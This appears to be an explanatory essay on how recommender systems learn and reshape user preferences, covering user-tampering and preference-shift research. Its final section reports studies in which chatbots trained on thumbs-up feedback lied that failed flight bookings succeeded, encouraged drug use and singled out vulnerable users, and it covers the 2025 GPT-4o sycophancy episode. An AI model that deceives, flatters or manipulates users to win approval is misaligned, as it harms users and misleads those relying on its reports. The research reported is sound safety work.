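Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people might describe their values in their own words, because a sentence can express wishes that sliders can't, such as "show me posts about safety and caring for others, but only when they are about politics". In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon imagined something similar, a recommender that would let a user write that she wanted to get fitter or spend more time with her friends, and would adjust what it showed her a little in that direction. It would also send her a monthly summary of how she had divided her time between, say, politics and sport, so that she could set the division she wanted.

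Language models have made it much easier to build feeds that follow a user's written request, because they can judge whether a post fits it. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) presents a method for controlling a recommender in ordinary language. On Bluesky, outside tools such as Skyfeed and Graze already help people design their own feeds.

A written instruction also supplies a normative assumption that people may find easy to accept, that what someone writes in a calm moment should count for more than what they tap at midnight. If the nightly viewer writes "nothing after the first hour, please", the platform no longer has to infer from his viewing whether he wants to stop. But if he deletes the instruction at 10.05 p.m. and writes it again the next morning, the platform has to decide which of these two deliberate acts to respect.

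People may also ask for things that make their feeds worse for themselves or others. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to Vendrov and Nixon's essay, imagined people using such an interface to look for evidence that their political opponents are terrible. Without meaning to be unfair, they would see one bad example, think there must be more, and find them, without ever looking for evidence to the contrary. The 2023 Twitter study gives this some support, since people asked for about as many attacks on the other side as engagement ranking had shown them.

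### When people know the system is learning

All these methods treat actions as evidence of what someone wants. That works less well once people know their actions are tracked and act to influence the system. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research on users' theories about how feeds work. Some people click "like" on posts that don't particularly interest them to push down the kind of post they want to avoid. A system that treats those likes as signs of interest misjudges what these people want to see.

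An anchor can fail for the same reason. If people learned that "See less often" had a strong effect, someone who enjoyed celebrity gossip might press it to keep herself from wasting an evening. The model from 2021 assumes that no one presses the button on posts they value, but she values these in the moment and presses it anyway. This may be the outcome she wants, but the button then records a decision about how she wants to spend her time instead of whether she enjoyed the post.

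It isn't obvious that a recommender should learn people's reflective preferences. Vendrov and Nixon want it to aim for something close to them, but Shah doubted that people are good at reflective judgments. He thought they might remove all the "unvirtuous fun" from their feeds and then stop using an app they had liked. He also worried about how a platform would apply the judgments. It could afford to collect only some thousands of them, so it would have to train a model to predict the rest. The model might give high scores to harmful posts unlike any it had seen in training. If the people who gave the judgments were unusually keen on self-improvement, the model would also take mindless entertainment away from everyone else.

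Another commenter suggested that a platform shouldn't rely on individual preferences alone. Panels of ordinary citizens could discuss what a recommender should aim for, and might choose a goal such as bridging social divides. Shah thought this could help, but pointed out that political news nearly always divides people, so a recommender with that goal might stop showing it and leave the public more ignorant. When Facebook tried to show less politics, it also showed less news from established outlets.

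### A testing ground for AI alignment?

Vendrov and Nixon's larger reason for caring about recommenders was that they thought working on them would help with AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people want. Both kinds of system have to learn goals from limited human feedback, understand wishes expressed in words, and withstand manipulation. Recommenders already have billions of users and face constant attacks from spammers and governments, so researchers could find out quickly which ideas work. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the whole alignment problem, though they stressed that they had little confidence in such figures.

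They also saw ways success could do harm. People who came to trust their feeds might also trust more powerful systems, for which the same methods no longer worked. A system that can reduce anger can also increase it, and the experiment that moved hostile posts on X used the same filter to do both. Sliders for values carry the same risk if a company or a government sets them for everyone.

Shah mainly objected that the essay hadn't shown there was a problem to solve. The essay claimed that recommenders damaged relationships, reduced people's ability to think and radicalised them politically, and it supported this with four links. Two were to news articles. The third was to a study of what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, which, if anything, described them using Facebook to keep up relationships. The fourth was about phones, and Shah saw no reason to blame recommenders rather than,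 say, email. He wasn't convinced that recommenders were harmless, but he thought that people who tried to improve them without a specific problem in mind were about as likely to make things worse as to make them better. He also thought that anyone whose real concern was advanced AI should work on that directly.

Vendrov and Nixon accepted the criticism of their evidence and added a note to the essay in October 2021 calling the evidence "quite weak and speculative". They replied that their main argument didn't depend on it, because a recommender that followed people's considered judgments would be an improvement even if present ones did no harm. That is true of their argument that recommenders are a testing ground, but their estimate of the direct benefit does depend on the evidence. They had calculated that people spend a combined total of about 100 million years on Facebook, YouTube and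 Netflix each year, and that making this time 1% better, a figure they guessed, would be worth a million years of healthy life.

Experiments since then, including those on Twitter and X, have provided some of the evidence Shah found missing, though they support narrower claims than the essay made. Recommenders do offer a testing ground, since they have real users whose actions and stated wishes conflict, the case that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns. But the platforms own most of the data and decide whether to try anything on it.

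## When the recommender changes what users want

People acquire tastes partly from what they see, but anchors, return times and sliders are all ways to discover tastes a person already has. Someone who has never watched a chess video may be following three tournaments a few months after her feed first shows her one. If showing an item today changes what she will click on next month, a system rewarded for next month's clicks can increase its reward by picking items for the change they cause.

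Suppose a woman has a 0.5 chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 0.3 chance of clicking on a political rant. Seeing one rant raises her chance of clicking on the next to 0.8. These invented numbers give the following totals over two visits.

| What the feed shows | First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rant, then cooking | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
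| Rant, then rant | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A short-sighted recommender picks whatever is most likely to get a click now, so it shows cooking both times. A far-sighted one adds up the likely clicks from both visits, so it starts with the rant. Over ten visits its lead grows, with 7.5 clicks against the short-sighted recommender's 5. The far-sighted system can change her tastes without anyone programming it to, as long as it has enough data to learn that early rants lead to more clicks later.

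Recommenders have traditionally chosen items for their immediate reward. But by 2022, companies including YouTube and Meta were working on versions that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most total reward.

### Learning to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes people's opinions as part of a strategy for maximising long-term engagement. Their definition compares the recommender with the same system trained in a hypothetical world where recommendations have no effect on anyone's tastes. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the original system is exploiting its influence.

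Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a simulated recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more attached to their own, which increases their chance of clicking on their own side's posts, up to a maximum of 75%.

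With left-wing users, the system learned to show left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user it had. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they liked, since nothing it showed could change them.

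The recommender takes the detour because it can produce more clicks. Showing a strong-left user only left-wing posts gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to bring her to the 75% ceiling, those ten would get one click and the remaining 20 posts would get 15, for a total of 16.

A much simpler rule performed about as well in the simulation. It recommended posts at random for the first ten, then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a milder one would have done nearly as well. The result also suggests that a platform could stop manipulating users with little loss in performance. The simple rule still polarises people by accident, though, because about a third of its random posts come from the other side.

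The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing studies in which exposure to opposing views had hardened people's opinions. The simulation therefore shows that a learning system can find and exploit such an effect where one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

### Staying close to "safe" changes

To avoid this, a platform would have to know how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate these changes and penalize those that look suspicious.

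Their model represents a simulated user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x. The value of an item to her is u · x, which is high when the two lists match. She sees a selection of items and is more likely to pick those she values more. Her preferences then shift towards ones that the items she expects to see would satisfy, though she tries not to move too far from what she values now. The researchers also made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

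Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict how users' preferences would shift under a recommender that nobody had used yet. They trained it on the kind of records a real platform keeps of what it offered and what people chose. When they tested the model in a simulation, its predictions were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of the simulation's rules. The method still has to assume how preferences lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this kind of assumption is unavoidable.

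The researchers don't try to define a bad change. They name two "safe" paths that they trust to be fairly harmless and treat anything far from both as suspect. On one path, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. On the other, they develop "naturally", which in practice means as they would if the recommender picked items at random. The penalised system maximises

value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

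so it gains little from leading a woman to love something that she would have disliked on either safe path.

| Total value of the items users chose, judged by | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

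The ordinary far-sighted system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by showing items that users would at first have considered worthless. The penalty brought it back close to the safe paths. The improvement in the bottom two rows is unsurprising, since the system was now optimizing those numbers directly. More encouragingly, the penalty worked nearly as well when the system trained only on the learned model of users. But that model overrated the version without a penalty, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. A platform relying on such a model would see signs of the problem but underestimate its size.

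The penalised system loses 30% of engagement, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, and ends up with less than even the short-sighted system. The random recommender is also an odd standard for what is natural. When the Indian platform gave people random posts, those who had previously seen the least hate began to see more of it.

These results all come from a simulation designed to reward manipulation. The researchers say that real settings may not reward it, and that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users lack.

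### Looking less far ahead

The simplest precaution is to keep recommenders short-sighted, which left the woman's tastes unchanged in the cooking example. This doesn't always work, because a system can change people without planning to.

*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook researchers, describes one way a feed can change what users want. Its model assumes that people drift slightly towards the kinds of items they already like and away from the rest. The feed responds by showing more of what they like, and they drift further. In the model, this process never settles, even when the drift is very mild. The chance that a user likes a favoured item climbs towards 1, and the chance for the others falls towards 0.

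Bhagat and colleagues also ran an experiment on a large video platform. For users who consistently saw a lot of videos that bordered on nudity, they demoted those videos. Exposure fell and overall engagement rose by 2%, so the old ranking had shown these videos more than served even the platform's own interests. YouTube reported something similar when it demoted tabloid videos. But Bhagat and colleagues report only exposure and engagement, so the experiment doesn't show that the feed had changed anyone's tastes.

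Clickbait is a case where planning further ahead helps. Suppose a misleading thumbnail has a 0.6 chance of a click today but leaves the user disillusioned, so that every later recommendation has only a 0.2 chance. An honest thumbnail has a 0.5 chance every time. A system that considers only the next click chooses the clickbait and averages 2.4 clicks over ten visits, whereas honest thumbnails would average 5. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to argue that no planning horizon is safe in general. A longer horizon gives the system more ways to influence users and more time to benefit from doing so, but it also makes the system account for delayed losses. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

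### Which version of the person should judge?

The same paper discusses what a recommender should aim for if its designers cared only about the user. In its example, Bob hates conspiracy theories, and his current self would rate each showing of one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each showing at +100. Leaving him alone counts as 0 and keeps him in his original state or returns him to it. The table gives the totals for showing him conspiracy theories three times in a row.

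| Who judges | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

A far-sighted engagement-ranked feed roughly judges by his preferences at each moment, which favours converting him if there are three or more steps. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because it favours converting him even if there is only one step and gives no weight to his original objections.

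Following Bob's earlier preferences gives the right answer here only because he wasn't a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them. If he had been, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and steer him back to them if he lost interest. Following earlier preferences can also make people unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. A system that followed this ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

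We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob is right. Suppose an app recommends morning runs instead of conspiracy theories. A man hates the first run but comes to love running and is grateful to the app. The numbers are the same in both cases, yet most people would call this influence welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that mathematics sometimes can't determine the correct aim, so someone has to decide which changes are legitimate.

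They examine five other aims, each with its own weakness.

| Aim | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the preferences he would have developed without the system | Can't help him become wiser than he would have been anyway, and can still influence him badly |
| Satisfy his current preferences, but only in ways that leave their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Satisfy him at this moment and ignore the future | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
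| Satisfy one set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may push him away from it, as with the poet |
| Act only where every possible version of him would be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last aim, which the researchers proposed themselves, allows influence that every version of the person would accept, such as a recommendation that helps a student learn. Because Bob's two selves disagree completely, it requires the system to leave him alone, and it would stop the running app too. The 2022 penalty is a compromise among three of these judges. A change absent from both safe paths would count against the system even if the user later valued it.

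Carroll and colleagues therefore see a choice between a cautious system that seldom helps and a more useful one whose designers have decided which influence is acceptable. They remain fairly hopeful, since people manage to help friends whose tastes are changing without first solving this problem. Friends can also use people's opinions about how they would like to change, which the model can't express directly. Bob, for example, might say that he would enjoy getting into jazz but doesn't want an app to alter his politics.

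### What happened to real viewers

A few posts can transform a simulated person, but real people seem harder to change, at least in their political opinions. The largest direct test, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), reports four experiments with 8,883 people. This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested YouTube's buttons.

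For the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with videos and recommendations collected from the real one. In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, then came back a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For a randomly chosen group, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, while everyone else's recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions again.

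The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their policy views, their hostility to the other party or their trust in the media. A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" by assigning people to a series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and again found little change in attitudes. The method could detect some effects, since the choice of first video did influence people with moderate views.

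These results count against the idea that a slanted feed quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. The slanted version was more one-sided than YouTube's real recommendations, which partly answers the objection that YouTube had already fixed its system in 2019. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from long exposure, or on a small group of susceptible people. They cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, in which nudges got more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

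The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether feeds change users. Indian users who saw random posts for nearly a year had political attitudes indistinguishable from other people's, while seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted opinions slightly and had a lasting effect on whom people followed. But none of these studies tested a recommender that chose posts in order to change people. The PNAS experiments measured opinions on two policies, whereas user tampering requires only a change in what someone clicks on. For example, a person could get hooked on videos about gun control without changing their mind about it.

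### Chatbots and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots raise a similar problem, because companies can train them on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training. They repeatedly retrained a small chatbot, which already had safety training, to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down from users simulated by other language models.

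Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways of pleasing users. When its attempt to book a flight failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs, and agreed with political opinions, however extreme. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and rated the chatbot well if they went ahead and enjoyed it, so it learned to leave out the risks. This example comes closest to the far-sighted recommender, which changes people first and is rewarded later.

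The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible answers. This behaviour is hard to see in averages. If the chatbot raised the share of thumbs-up among the vulnerable 2% from 20% to 90%, the overall share would rise by only 1.4 points, which would look to a company like a small improvement.

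Two obvious fixes only partly worked. Mixing in safety training improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then began talking people out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

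No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings to reward manipulation. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made a chatbot better at convincing real people that its wrong answers were right.

Five months later, a related problem affected real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings reward therefore probably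 contributed, but no published test separates its effect from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's decision to release the update resembles several at Facebook. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' response. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the company began restoring the old version the next day. It has since promised to let testers' concerns like these block a release even when A/B tests look good.

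The case closely resembles feeds in that both companies trained on a quick sign of approval and then checked the result with much the same sign. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, so the case is a warning for platforms that hope to replace engagement with ratings.

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people wrote, a chatbot composes a reply for one person and can deceive her about what it has just done. Flattery is also easier to notice than a slow change in the mix of posts, which may be why OpenAI needed only days to recognise its mistake. Neither case is clear evidence that users' preferences changed. The people who liked the flattering GPT‑4o probably liked flattery already, and most of the simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had designed them to.

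OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with praise that people soon tire of, much as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. It would help less with a user who has come to depend on a chatbot that always agrees with her, because after six months she might honestly report being very satisfied, as the converted Bob would.
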